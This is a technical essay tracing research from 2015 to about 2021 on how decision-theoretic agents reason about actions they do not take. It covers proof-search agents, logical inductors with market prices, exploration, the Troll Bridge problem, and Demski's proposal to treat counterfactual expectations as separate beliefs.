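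Eisenstat's description of the proof-search agent fits Slepnev's 2011 agent, which needs a proven payoff for every action before it will choose. It is too generous to the 2010 agent, which acts on the best payoff it has proved, even if it knows nothing about the alternatives. Suppose action 2 provably yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 or 0 depending on a fact that PA can't settle. The 2010 agent takes action 2. An agent with a reasonable prior that gives the favourable case a probability of 0.9 values action 1 at 9 and takes that instead. This doesn't make conditioning work in the original example, where PA proves a payoff for both actions.

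A reasoner with limited time needn't be certain of theorems it hasn't proved, but it would probably still find the misleading theorem early, because that is the one with the short proof. Garrabrant's construction is more likely to avoid this problem. It adds the false assumption first and doesn't guarantee that every theorem of PA will hold afterwards, so Eisenstat's argument doesn't apply to it. If "PA is consistent" and the rule for U() are added before the many sentences needed for Gödel's theorem, action 1 yields 10.

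The argument also concerns how someone else judges a proof-search agent. Line 2 of Eisenstat's proof depends on that agent's code, which returns 1 only after finding a certain proof. An agent that conditions on a prior takes action 1 if the expected payoff is high enough, which doesn't by itself imply that PA has proved anything. Showing that such an agent is mistaken about its own action requires a world designed around how it decides, which the later Troll Bridge problem provides.

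## Market prices for mathematical statements, 2016 to 2018

An agent that chooses by conditioning needs probabilities that a program can compute and that leave its own action uncertain until it has decided. Garrabrant's 2015 construction doesn't provide them, because no program can carry it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that provides such probabilities. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, revises the probabilities as it computes, and treats them as market prices.

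### Shares in sentences

Every sentence has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the market quotes a price Pₙ(X) between 0 and 1 for a share in X, and anyone can buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the sentence has a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proven sentences. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

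A trader is a program that takes the day's number and the history of prices as input and outputs orders. Only traders whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n matter. Their orders also have to vary continuously with the prices, because each day's prices depend on that day's orders. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, no price would balance the market. But with continuous orders, there is some price at which they neither buy nor sell.

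A trader's holdings on day n have one value for each way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proven so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about five dollars. Every share is then worth a dollar, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day from then on. The market therefore fails the criterion.

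A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y. Ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents cost five dollars. Once "X or Y" is on the list, every remaining valuation makes at least one of them true, so the ten pairs are worth at least ten dollars.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. It then uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which that trader cannot make unlimited gains. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

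### What the prices guarantee

A logical inductor's price for every theorem tends to 1, and its price for every refutable sentence tends to 0. A simple program could do the same by setting every price to 0 and raising it to 1 when it finds a proof. But a logical inductor can also price theorems near 1 before their proofs are found. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, one for each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

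For example, suppose a program returns 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but its running time grows so fast that nobody can compute the nth output by day n. The price on day n of "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches one dollar as n grows. If it kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least a cent, and start again. The trader would never risk more than a dollar, and its profits would grow without limit.

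When efficient traders cannot predict which statements in a sequence are true, such as statements that certain very remote digits of pi are 7, the price of the nth statement on day n settles near the frequency of true statements, here 10%. The price of a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute, such as "PA is consistent", converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

All of this holds only in the long run, and the criterion sets no time by which it must start. If every price on day 23 were changed to 0, the market would still be a logical inductor. Bad prices eventually get corrected because somebody can make money from them.

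### Dividing by the price of an action

For a coherent reasoner, the probability of a payoff given an untaken action is zero divided by zero. A logical inductor can give this probability a value as long as the action's price is above zero. Suppose "the agent takes the ten" costs 2 cents today, and "the agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars" costs 1.8 cents. The conditional probability of the ten dollars is then 1.8 / 2 = 0.9, even if the agent later turns out to have taken the five. The algorithm has already computed both prices as rational numbers, so the agent only has to divide them.

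Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of Y given X as

Pₙ(X and Y) / Pₙ(X), if this is less than 1, and otherwise 1.

The cap is necessary because market prices may not yet reflect the logical relationship between "X and Y" and X. If "X and Y" costs 12 cents and X costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio would be 1,200%. When X has a price of exactly zero, every Y gets probability 1 by convention.

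For a payoff U between 0 and 1, they define the expectation with precision k by adding up the probabilities that U exceeds each of k thresholds:

E(U) = (1/k) × [P(U > 0) + P(U > 1/k) + ... + P(U > (k−1)/k)].

If k is 10 and the market is certain that U is 0.5, the first five terms are 1 and the rest are 0, so the result is 0.5. Replacing each probability with one conditional on an action gives that action's expected payoff.

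Conditioning all the prices of a logical inductor on a sentence X gives a logical inductor for the original theory with X as an extra axiom. This theorem doesn't give an agent the guarantee it needs about actions it doesn't take. If X is "A() = 10" and the agent takes the five, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Once the contradiction surfaces, no consistent valuation remains in which a trader could be rich, so no trader can exploit any prices, and every market is a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. The theorem therefore allows any prices conditional on X, just as X, being false, implies every payoff.

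Garrabrant and colleagues list reasonable answers to counterpossible questions among the things one would want from a logical reasoner. Their example is that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. They call it "interesting but unclear" whether their algorithm provides such answers, and they stress that it is not a decision-making algorithm.

### An agent that trusts the market

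The obvious way to turn it into one is to take the action with the higher conditional expected payoff. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tried this on the two banknotes. The agent faces the choice again every day, so there is a sequence of agents Aₙ and payoffs Uₙ. The payoff is

Uₙ = Aₙ / 10,

which is 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. The agent is

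- Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10);
- Aₙ = 10 otherwise.

Garrabrant shows that for some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the five every day, although one would hope it would take the ten.

His argument uses conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition is false. Sam Eisenstat pointed out in the comments that traders can build them from ordinary shares. Suppose "Aₙ = 10" costs 2 cents and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" costs 1 cent, so that the conditional probability of the full payoff is one half. To bet that this is too high, a trader sells 100 shares of the second sentence for a dollar and spends the dollar on 50 shares of the first. If the agent takes the five, all 150 shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the ten and gets the full payoff, the trader owes 100 dollars and receives 50, so it loses 50.

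Now suppose that one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market. Each day goes as follows:

1. The trader uses its wealth on conditional contracts that hold Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) near 0.5 and Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10) near 0.
2. Other traders may know better, but they are too poor to move these figures much.
3. Since 0.5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five and gets 0.5.
4. The contracts about the five pay out, and the trader loses nothing on them because 0.5 was the right price.
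5. The contracts about the ten are void, so the trader loses nothing on those either.

The next day the trader has the same wealth and does the same again. This requires the deductive process to work out Aₙ and Uₙ before the following day. If that takes longer, the trader can act only on days far enough apart for the process to finish.

This market doesn't violate the criterion. A trader who bets that taking the ten would pay well is right, but its contracts are void too, so it earns nothing and never becomes rich enough to change the price. In the earlier example, a trader could profit from "X or Y" without a proof of either because the shares were worth more than they cost in every remaining valuation. But once the agent has taken the five, the contracts about the ten are worth nothing in every remaining valuation.

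Garrabrant regards this as another form of the spurious counterfactuals in proof-search agents, with a market price in place of the proof. The low price on taking the ten-dollar note stops the agent from taking it, so the price is never tested.

The result is that some logical inductor misleads the agent, not that all of them do. A reader asked whether the rich trader was representative of the difficulty or just one unlucky case. Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyze precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case. He expected such worst cases to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

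The same reader suggested bringing in new traders before each decision, with enough money to keep the price of every action above some minimum. The rich trader would then have to treat both actions as possible. Eisenstat didn't see how this would help. A higher price for "Aₙ = 10" doesn't make the agent take the ten, and unless the agent takes it, the contracts are void and the rich trader keeps its money.

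### A repair that uses proofs

In another comment, Slepnev noted that agents with a halting oracle can solve the problem even without the chicken rule. He concluded that the fault seemed to lie in the approximation rather than in what was being approximated. Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability would fix this case. One such idea was to require the prices to respect "and", "or" and "not" exactly, and to give probability 1 to everything already proven.

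"Aₙ = 10 implies Uₙ = 1" has a very short proof from the definition of Uₙ, so the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ ≠ 1" is zero. If "Aₙ = 10" has any positive price, however small, the expected payoff is 1 for taking the ten and 0.5 for taking the five. The agent therefore takes the ten, and no amount of betting can change this.

Eisenstat didn't think this solved the general problem. Logical inductors were meant to handle decisions where the agent can't prove in time what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. Without a proof, nothing determines the conditional price. And where PA proves the wrong conditional, as it did in his 2015 example, the repair would force the agent to believe it.

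### Exploration

If the trouble is that untested prices go uncorrected, the agent can test them. Garrabrant's next agent takes each action a small proportion of the time, for some small ε such as 0.01. It goes through these rules in order:

- if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, take the five;
- if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, take the ten;
- if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), take the five;
- otherwise, take the ten.

The first two rules resemble the chicken rule, except that a low market price triggers them instead of a proof.

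The agent uses no randomness, but its explorations look random to the market. Suppose it normally takes the ten. Then "Aₙ = 5" is true exactly when its own price is below ε, much like the sentence about its own price being below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences converge to the threshold. The price of "Aₙ = 5" therefore stays so close to ε that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below. If the price were reliably below ε, the agent would reliably take the five, and a trader could profit by buying the share for a cent.

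To keep the expected payoff of the ten near 0, the rich trader has to sell contracts on a high payoff for almost nothing. Whenever the agent explores the ten, the trader has to pay a dollar on each contract. This money goes to traders who priced the ten correctly, and after enough explorations the rich trader is ruined and the others set the price.

Garrabrant states that the agent then takes the ten on all but a proportion ε of days. More exactly, the lower density of days on which it takes the five is at most ε, so the share of such days to date keeps returning to about ε or less, although it might rise above that in between. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives up half its payoff on one day in a hundred, which reduces the average from 1 to 0.995.

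That loss is small when the choice is between banknotes. But other decisions include actions an agent should never take even once, and an agent that explores takes those too. With ε = 0.01, it would take the disastrous option about ten times in a thousand decisions.

### When exploring differs from choosing

Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it expects that action to have the best result or because the exploration rule applied, and the action's consequences can differ between the two cases. For example, the two cases take different amounts of computing time and, more importantly, others may be able to predict one but not the other.

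He shows this with a different payoff:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent gains a little by taking the ten and a lot if the market assigns a high probability to the agent taking the five. This is essentially Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are as follows.

| What the agent usually does | Price of "Aₙ = 5" | Payoff if it takes the five | Payoff if it takes the ten |
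|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Takes the ten | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the five does almost ten times as well as one that usually takes the ten. But within each row, the ten pays 0.005 more. The agent takes its less usual action only when it explores, and the market can't foresee exploration, so the price doesn't adjust for it. An agent that starts out taking the five therefore gets slightly more on the days when it explores the ten. It switches to the ten, the price of "Aₙ = 5" falls to 0.01, and its payoff falls from 0.104 to 0.011. It doesn't switch back, because it gets only 0.006 on the days when it explores the five.

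The conditional expectations in this example accurately describe what happens on the days when the agent takes each action. But the agent needs to know what would happen if it made a habit of the other action, and the expectations don't describe that. The would-be security guard in Demski and Garrabrant's example has the same problem.

The agent fails in the same way in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful and tries to imitate it. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier game between two copies, and both players begin by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the agent's explorations, so an exploratory defection gives the agent 3 instead of 2, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects as well. Both end up with 1, but the agent still sees no connection between its choice and the opponent's.

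A stronger predictor would remove this difficulty. If the predictor can predict the agent's explorations, the agent gets 0.105 when it explores the five and 0.01 when it explores the ten, so its experience correctly favors the five. Garrabrant therefore gives the predictor more computing power before turning to his second obstacle, which concerns facts the agent has already computed.

Exploring less and less often reduces the direct losses from exploration. An agent that explores with probability 1/n on day n does so only about 14 times in the first million days, but never stops. Follow-ups to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* include an August 2017 post on density-zero exploration, in which the share of exploring days tends to zero, and a March 2018 post on a difficulty with it. Rarer exploration doesn't make the explorations easier to foresee, so the problem in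 the Newcomb example remains. It also pushes the price of the untaken action towards zero, where conditional probabilities are least reliable.

### Why small prices are a problem

Alex Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* starts from that unreliability and attributes it to one of the logical inductor's main strengths. A logical inductor learns to give false statements an extremely low price long before anyone can refute them. If an agent takes the five every day, the price of "Aₙ = 10" soon drops to almost nothing. The conditional probability is then a ratio of two tiny prices, and a trader can change it at very little expense. If "Aₙ = 10" costs a hundredth of a cent, a trader can raise the conditional probability from 0.05 to 0.95 by raising the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" by less than that amount.

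Appel also thinks that people don't reason about suppositions by dividing one probability by another. When asked what a shortage of lumber in Estonia would do to the price of pencils, people imagine the shortage and consider what would happen to pencil prices. They don't estimate the probability of the shortage and the probability of both the shortage and higher pencil prices, then divide the second by the first. They seem to start from the conditional probability and use it to work out the probability of both events.

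*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* also avoids the division. It gives the traders each possible action as an input, rewards them for predicting what would follow from it, and keeps a separate set of beliefs for each action. Appel's proposal instead changes what the shares are worth, using the lengths of proofs to assign a value to a sentence under a supposition, even when the supposition is false.

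### Values from the lengths of refutations

Let S be a finite set of suppositions that may contradict each other, and let r(S) be the length of the shortest derivation of a contradiction from S. Let r(S, X) be the same length when X is available as an additional assumption. Appel's first candidate for the value of X in the world of S is

r(S, X) / r(S).

If refuting S takes 1,000 symbols but refuting S together with X takes only 50, then X fits badly into the world of S and has the value 50/1,000, or 0.05. If S is consistent and refutes X, the ratio is a finite number divided by infinity, which correctly gives X the value 0.

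However, a sentence and its negation may both get too high a value. Whether some remote digit of pi is even has nothing to do with the banknotes, so neither "the digit is even" nor "the digit is odd" helps to refute the claim that the agent takes the ten, and both have the value 1. And if S is consistent and doesn't refute X, the ratio is infinity over infinity.

Appel therefore uses the ratio only as an upper limit and separately requires the values of X and "not X" to add up to 1. This is possible only if the two upper limits add up to at least 1. To ensure this, one has to count lengths so that refutations of X and Y combine into a refutation of "X or Y" whose length is their sum. For example, if S with X takes 300 symbols to refute and S with "not X" takes 500, a proof by cases refutes S in 800. The limits are then at least 300/800 and 500/800, which add up to 1.

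The denominator also needs a correction. Suppose that X and Y each take 100 symbols to refute, given S, and that proving Y equivalent to "not X" takes 800 symbols of Boolean algebra. Refuting S then takes 1,000 symbols, so X and Y each have an upper limit of 0.1, although their values should add up to 1. Assuming "X or Y" without proof shortens the refutation to 200 symbols and raises both limits to 0.5. Appel therefore divides by m(S), the length of the shortest refutation of S that may assume any one sentence that follows from S by Boolean algebra alone.

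A reader objected that m(S) would always be tiny, because a contradictory S implies every sentence, including an outright contradiction. Appel replied that the restriction to Boolean algebra prevents this. Deriving a contradiction from "A() = 10" requires arithmetic, so the contradiction isn't among the free sentences. The definition fails for suppositions that are contradictory by Boolean algebra alone, such as "X and not X".

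A value V for the world of S then has to meet five conditions:

1. V(X) is at most r(S, X) / m(S).
2. Sentences that are equivalent given S by Boolean algebra have the same value.
3. V(X) + V(not X) = 1.
4. S itself has the value 1.
5. V(X or Y) is at most V(X) + V(Y).

Without the second condition, a trader could make a guaranteed profit. Two very long sentences X and Y might be equivalent even though X and "not Y" both have low values. A market that gives equivalent sentences the same price would then sell a share against X and a share against "not Y" for one dollar in total, and together they would be worth more than that.

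For the two banknotes, let S contain the code of both programs, the arithmetic needed to run them, and the supposition that A() = 10. Suppose that refuting S requires running the agent and takes 1,000 symbols, with no Boolean shortcut. Adding "U() ≠ 10" leads to a contradiction in 50 symbols, because the code pays 10 when A() is 10. So "U() ≠ 10" has a value of at most 0.05 and "U() = 10" has a value of at least 0.95, whether or not the agent takes the ten. For the digit of pi, by contrast, the upper limits allow any two values that add up to 1.

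### Values that are not probabilities

The fifth condition, called subadditivity, is weaker than the rule that probabilities add up over incompatible sentences. In Appel's system, they are guaranteed to add up only for a sentence and its negation. A valuation, the general term for such an assignment, gives the supposition the value 1, a contradiction the value 0, and "X or Y" no more than the sum of the values of X and Y.

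Appel gives an example in which no probability distribution works. Exactly one of four events must happen. Each event has the value 1/2, and so does the statement that one of any given two or three of them happens. These values satisfy the third, fourth and fifth conditions, and one can assume that they satisfy the others. If market prices form a probability distribution, one share in each of the four events costs one dollar in total. At 1/2 each, the shares are worth two dollars, so a trader gains a dollar whatever the individual prices are.

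An agent that uses these values has to be careful about how it computes an expected payoff. If the four events bring payoffs of 4, 6, 8 and 10, multiplying each by its value and adding the results gives 14, which is more than the agent can get. The threshold method that Garrabrant and colleagues use for expectations works better. The payoff is certain to exceed any amount below 4 and exceeds any amount from 4 up to 10 with value 1/2, so the expected payoff is 4 + 6/2 = 7, which is at least within the range of the payoffs.

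Real proof lengths can also violate the rule of probability that a sentence is never more likely than something it implies. A complicated sentence may be harder to refute than a simple one that follows from it, because the refutation has to begin by deriving the simple sentence. Appel says one can still construct the prices to obey the rule, even if the values don't.

Appel was "pretty sure" that valuations meeting all five conditions exist whenever Boolean algebra alone doesn't refute S, but could show this only for the first four. Appel asked readers for counterexamples, or for a way of counting proof lengths that would make the fifth condition work. The post leaves to a sequel the argument that the definition keeps traders from extracting unlimited money.

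Even if such valuations exist, they have the same weakness as the proof-length conjecture. In Eisenstat's counterexample, suppose the agent searches proofs of up to a million symbols and the misleading proof that action 1 yields 0 is 200 symbols long. Adding "U() = 10" to the supposition that the agent takes action 1 produces a contradiction after about 200 symbols, whereas refuting the supposition alone takes about a million. Unless a Boolean shortcut shortens that second refutation, the value of "U() = 10" is at most about 0.0002. Under this valuation, action 1 would almost certainly yield nothing, which is the answer Eisenstat had objected to.

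## Whether counterfactual probabilities must obey proofs, 2018 to 2023

Appel's values follow the misleading proof in Eisenstat's example because they depend only on proofs. A logical inductor also provides joint probabilities for the agent's action and its payoff, but these don't determine what the agent should hold fixed when it supposes that it acts differently. A 2018 example about guessing a coin toss shows this.

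### One distribution, several counterfactuals

Suppose someone guesses heads and the coin lands tails. How would the coin have landed if they had guessed tails? The obvious answer is that it would still have landed tails, so the guess would have been right. This answer holds the coin fixed and varies the guess.

Let X be the exclusive-or of the guess and the coin, which is true when they differ. They did differ, so if we hold X fixed instead, then had the guess been tails, the coin would have shown heads and the guesser would still have been wrong.

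This is silly, but the probabilities alone don't rule it out. If the guess and the coin are fair and independent, each of their four combinations has probability 1/4. X is then also fair and independent of the guess, and any two of the three variables determine the third. The same probabilities describe both an ordinary toss and a rigged game in which a conjuror draws lots to decide whether the guesser will win, then places the coin after hearing the guess. In the rigged game, holding X fixed is correct. People can tell the games apart because they know how coins and conjurors work. For mathematical facts, a logical inductor gives only the joint distribution.

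The example came with a definition. Let κ(y | a) be the probability of outcome y given action a. A thin counterfactual is a random variable Z, whose distribution does not depend on the action, together with a rule λ(y | a, z) that gives the outcome's probability for each action and each value of Z. Averaging over Z has to return the original probabilities:

Σ P(z) × λ(y | a, z) = κ(y | a), summing over all values z.

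Either the coin or X can serve as Z. A thick counterfactual is an account that also specifies which Z is correct. Pearl's causal models provide one for physical events, but in 2018 nobody had one for logical uncertainty. A reader suggested holding the simpler statement fixed, but admitted that this depends on an arbitrary choice of basic terms. For example, someone who takes X as basic can define the coin as the exclusive-or of the guess and X, which makes X the simpler statement.

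All thin counterfactuals built on the same κ agree about what to expect from an action before anything else is known. The guesser, for example, wins half the time either way. They differ only about what would have happened under another action, given what did happen. The definition therefore assumes that κ is a sound guide to action. This is the difficulty in the case of the two banknotes, because once the agent is certain to take the five, the joint distribution no longer determines κ for the ten, and any payoff satisfies the definition.

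### Troll Bridge

The conditional probability may be the wrong thing to use even where it exists. Demski (2019) argues this in *Troll Bridge*, using a problem whose results he credits to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", an outcome worth −10.

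In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA, and the agent searches for proofs about its payoffs. This version restates Eisenstat's two-program counterexample of 2015 as a story. Demski doesn't blame that agent for staying off the bridge, because the bridge's safety depends on the consistency of the agent's own logic, which the agent can't prove. An agent that uses probabilities doesn't have this excuse, because it can weigh a small risk against a large gain.

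So let the agent have coherent probabilities that respect logic, in the sense that whatever PA refutes gets probability 0. It decides as follows:

- if P(cross) = 0, cross;
- if P(not cross) = 0, don't cross;
- otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, and don't cross if they tie.

The first two rules are a probabilistic form of the chicken rule, and they keep the conditional expectations defined. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

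Let S be the sentence "A() = cross implies U() = −10". PA can reason about the two programs like this:

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either the first rule fired, or crossing had the higher expected payoff.
3. Since S is provable, "the agent crosses and does not get −10" has probability 0. If P(cross) is positive, the expected payoff of crossing is therefore −10, which is less than 0.
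4. So the first rule must have fired.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 derive S from the supposition in line 1. PA therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

Line 7 uses Löb's theorem to turn a conditional statement about a hypothetical proof into an actual proof. The agent now has to believe that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it wades.

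The size of the risk does not matter. As in Eisenstat's earlier example, conditioning on the action singles out the cases where things go wrong, however unlikely they are. Demski notes that the agent would still not cross if the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001. It would give up 10 to avoid that loss, even if it were almost certain that its logic was sound.

The same agent takes the ten-dollar note, because PA proves from the code of U() that taking it yields 10, and the first rule keeps the probability of taking it above zero. Demski describes the result as a catch-22, since the chicken rule protects an agent from the spurious proofs about banknotes but exposes it to the proof about the bridge.

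### Whether the agent has made a mistake

Several readers tried to avoid this conclusion. One pointed out that the purely logical version depends on what the agent does by default when it has proved nothing better. Demski replied that the troll can be changed so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Another reader thought the argument proved too much, because one could replace the explosion with "1 = 2" and derive that crossing implies 1 = 2. That version fails because it needs PA to infer "1 = 2" from "PA is inconsistent", which would amount to PA proving its own consistency. In Troll Bridge, the corresponding step follows from the troll's program.

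A more serious objection is that line 3 assumes the agent's probabilities reflect every proof that exists. A real agent with limited time might value crossing highly only because it hasn't found the proof of S yet. Repairing the step requires reading "provable" as "found by the agent's search", which the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover. Demski replied that versions for bounded searches exist, though they need extra assumptions, and nothing guarantees in general that a bounded search will find the right proof.

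Demski claims that a logical inductor with exploration also fails against a troll that punishes exploratory crossings too. The inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop permanently once it finds the Löbian proof. He doesn't give the derivation, and at least one participant in a related discussion didn't believe the claim. The sceptic asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth was determined to cross. The reply was that wealth won't protect such a trader if the market moves a price to 1 as soon as a proof appears. This seems right for such a market, but it leaves open how much of the failure comes from that pricing rule.

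Some readers saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. One argued that an agent that acts only on proofs could cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Demski conceded that this view is not obviously crazy, but he compared the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players expose their queens and that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves, so the sacrifice will fail. This reasoning is circular, because the move looks bad only if making it is a sign of incompetence, which it is only because the move looks bad.

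Another commenter distinguished between an observer and the agent itself. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge is right to expect an explosion, because the observer learns something from the action. The agent is choosing the action, so it shouldn't treat it as evidence about itself. Demski agreed.

I would not call an agent irrational merely because some troll can hurt it, and Demski doesn't either. A troll that punishes exploration can also stop a simple trial-and-error learner from ever learning to cross, but only if the learner starts out pessimistic, since an optimistic one crosses from the first day. Troll Bridge is worse because no starting belief helps the agent.

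### Counterfactuals as separate beliefs

In the proof above, line 3 turns a theorem about crossing into a low value for crossing. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, proposes to block this step by making the agent's expectations about what would follow from an action a separate part of its beliefs. The agent doesn't compute these expectations from its conditional probabilities, and a proof doesn't have to determine them.

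He credits the underlying attitude to Eisenstat and compares it to the history of probability. Anyone who tried to invent the probability axioms by first working out the objectively correct belief for every situation would have made no progress. The axioms determine only which beliefs are consistent with each other. Likewise, the subjective theory of counterfactuals replaces the search for the correct procedure with a search for the constraints that separate rational counterfactual beliefs from irrational ones.

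The minimal version, which Demski calls permissive, adds a new kind of sentence to the agent's language. C(Y | X) means that Y would hold if X did. It has one main axiom:

C(Y | X) and X together imply Y.

The agent's counterfactual beliefs must be true for the action it takes, but they can be almost anything for the actions it doesn't take. The agent always takes the action that looks best according to these beliefs, with no chicken rule and no forced exploration. It experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting.

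In the banknote example, the agent can therefore keep believing either "the ten would yield 10" or "the ten would yield nothing" after proving that it will take the five, because the four-line spurious proof establishes nothing about C. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the ten yielding 10 and otherwise expects nothing from it. Trying the ten once costs 4 on average, since the agent gives up 5 for an expected 1. If the ten does yield 10, the agent gains an extra 5 on every later day, so the expected gain before trying it is 0.5 per later day. An agent that cares equally about all its days will therefore try the ten if it expects more than eight further choices, and the axiom then forces it to correct its belief. An agent that expects fewer choices takes the five without breaking any rule.

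### Bets on one's own action

Demski nevertheless thinks the permissive version is wrong, because a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive version, eventually agreed.

A small Newcomb's problem shows how the money can be lost. One box holds 1, and the other holds 10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the first box alone. The agent thinks it equally likely to take one box or two. Given that it takes one box, it expects 10. But it evaluates its choice by holding the contents of the boxes fixed, so its counterfactual expectation for taking one box is only 5. The bookmaker then proceeds as follows:

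1. Before the choice, he sells the agent a contract for 9 that pays whatever the agent gets from taking one box. If the agent takes both boxes, the contract is void and he returns the money. By its conditional expectation, the agent gains 1.
2. At the moment of choice, he offers to buy the contract back for 6 if the agent takes one box. By its counterfactual expectation, the contract is worth 5, so the agent again gains 1.
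3. He also bets 1 with the agent at even odds, which the agent considers fair, that it will take both boxes.

The agent loses money on the bets whether it takes one box or both. If it takes one box, it loses 3 on the contract and wins 1 on the side bet. If it takes both, it loses 1.

Like most arguments of this kind, this one requires the agent to judge each bet separately, and one could reply that a sensible agent would foresee the second offer and refuse the first. The argument also requires the action to have positive probability. If the agent is certain to take the five-dollar note, every contract about the ten is void, and nobody can make money from the agent's belief that the ten is worthless. So the betting argument does not by itself solve the five-and-ten problem. It helps only an agent that gives some probability to taking the ten and has accurate conditional expectations about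 it.

Demski therefore has two demands that seem to conflict. Counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, but an agent that computes one from the other won't cross the bridge. He proposes that they need to agree only in the situations that actually arise.

If an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for wading, nobody can exploit it. If it had a proof of S, its conditional expectation for crossing would drop to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It would then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. PA can therefore no longer show that S would be true if it were provable, so this argument can't use Löb's theorem to prove S, and the conditional expectation can stay at 10 as well. The two expectations would differ only if the agent had a proof of S, which never happens.

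One could design a troll that punishes any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski answers that such a troll blows up the bridge for every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide by them don't cross. No agent could then get across, so staying off the bridge would be correct.

A critic found it alarming that an agent should disregard a proof about what its action leads to. Demski replied that the agent would be contradicting logic but not experience, since it could have crossed many such bridges safely. This is less reassuring when the bridge is unfamiliar. The agent may have an ordinary proof, from the weight of its load and the strength of the planks, that the bridge will collapse, and the theory doesn't yet provide a way to tell that proof from the Löbian one.

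### What the traders would have to learn

Demski prefers a version he calls restrictive, which would add constraints that make the counterfactual expectations approach the conditional ones as the agent learns, without forcing them to be equal at all times. He had not constructed it, and the obstacle appears when traders bet on counterfactuals in the small Newcomb's problem.

Suppose most of the market's money belongs to traders who assume the boxes' contents don't depend on the agent's choice. While each action has a probability of one half, these traders value taking one box at 5 and taking both at 6. A trader who understands the predictor expects 10 from taking one box and 1 from taking both, so this trader buys a share in the payoff of taking one box for 5 and sells a share in the payoff of taking both for 6.

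If the agent takes one box and gets 10, the trader makes 5 on the first share. But the other traders now believe that the second box was full and that taking both would have yielded 11. The share that the trader sold for 6 therefore rises to 11, and the trader loses 5 on it. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the trader gains on the second share and loses the same amount on the first. The trader never makes a profit, even though it predicts every observed payoff correctly.

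Refunding bets on untaken actions would fix this, because the trader would keep the first 5. The usual conditional bets give this refund, but their prices come from the ratio P(X and Y) / P(X), which has to follow every proof that X implies Y, so the Troll Bridge argument applies again. Demski therefore wants a basic conditional bet whose price doesn't have to follow such proofs. Philosophers have doubted that the ratio defines conditional probability when P(X) is zero. Demski goes much further and would let an agent depart from the ratio even when P(X) is positive.

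Refunds also cause a problem in the five-and-ten case, because they let Garrabrant's rich trader keep the ten-dollar note looking worthless without losing money. Demski expects that an agent using such bets would still need the chicken rule, but he thinks the agent could cross the bridge anyway, because the rule would no longer be the only possible reason for crossing once a proof of S existed.

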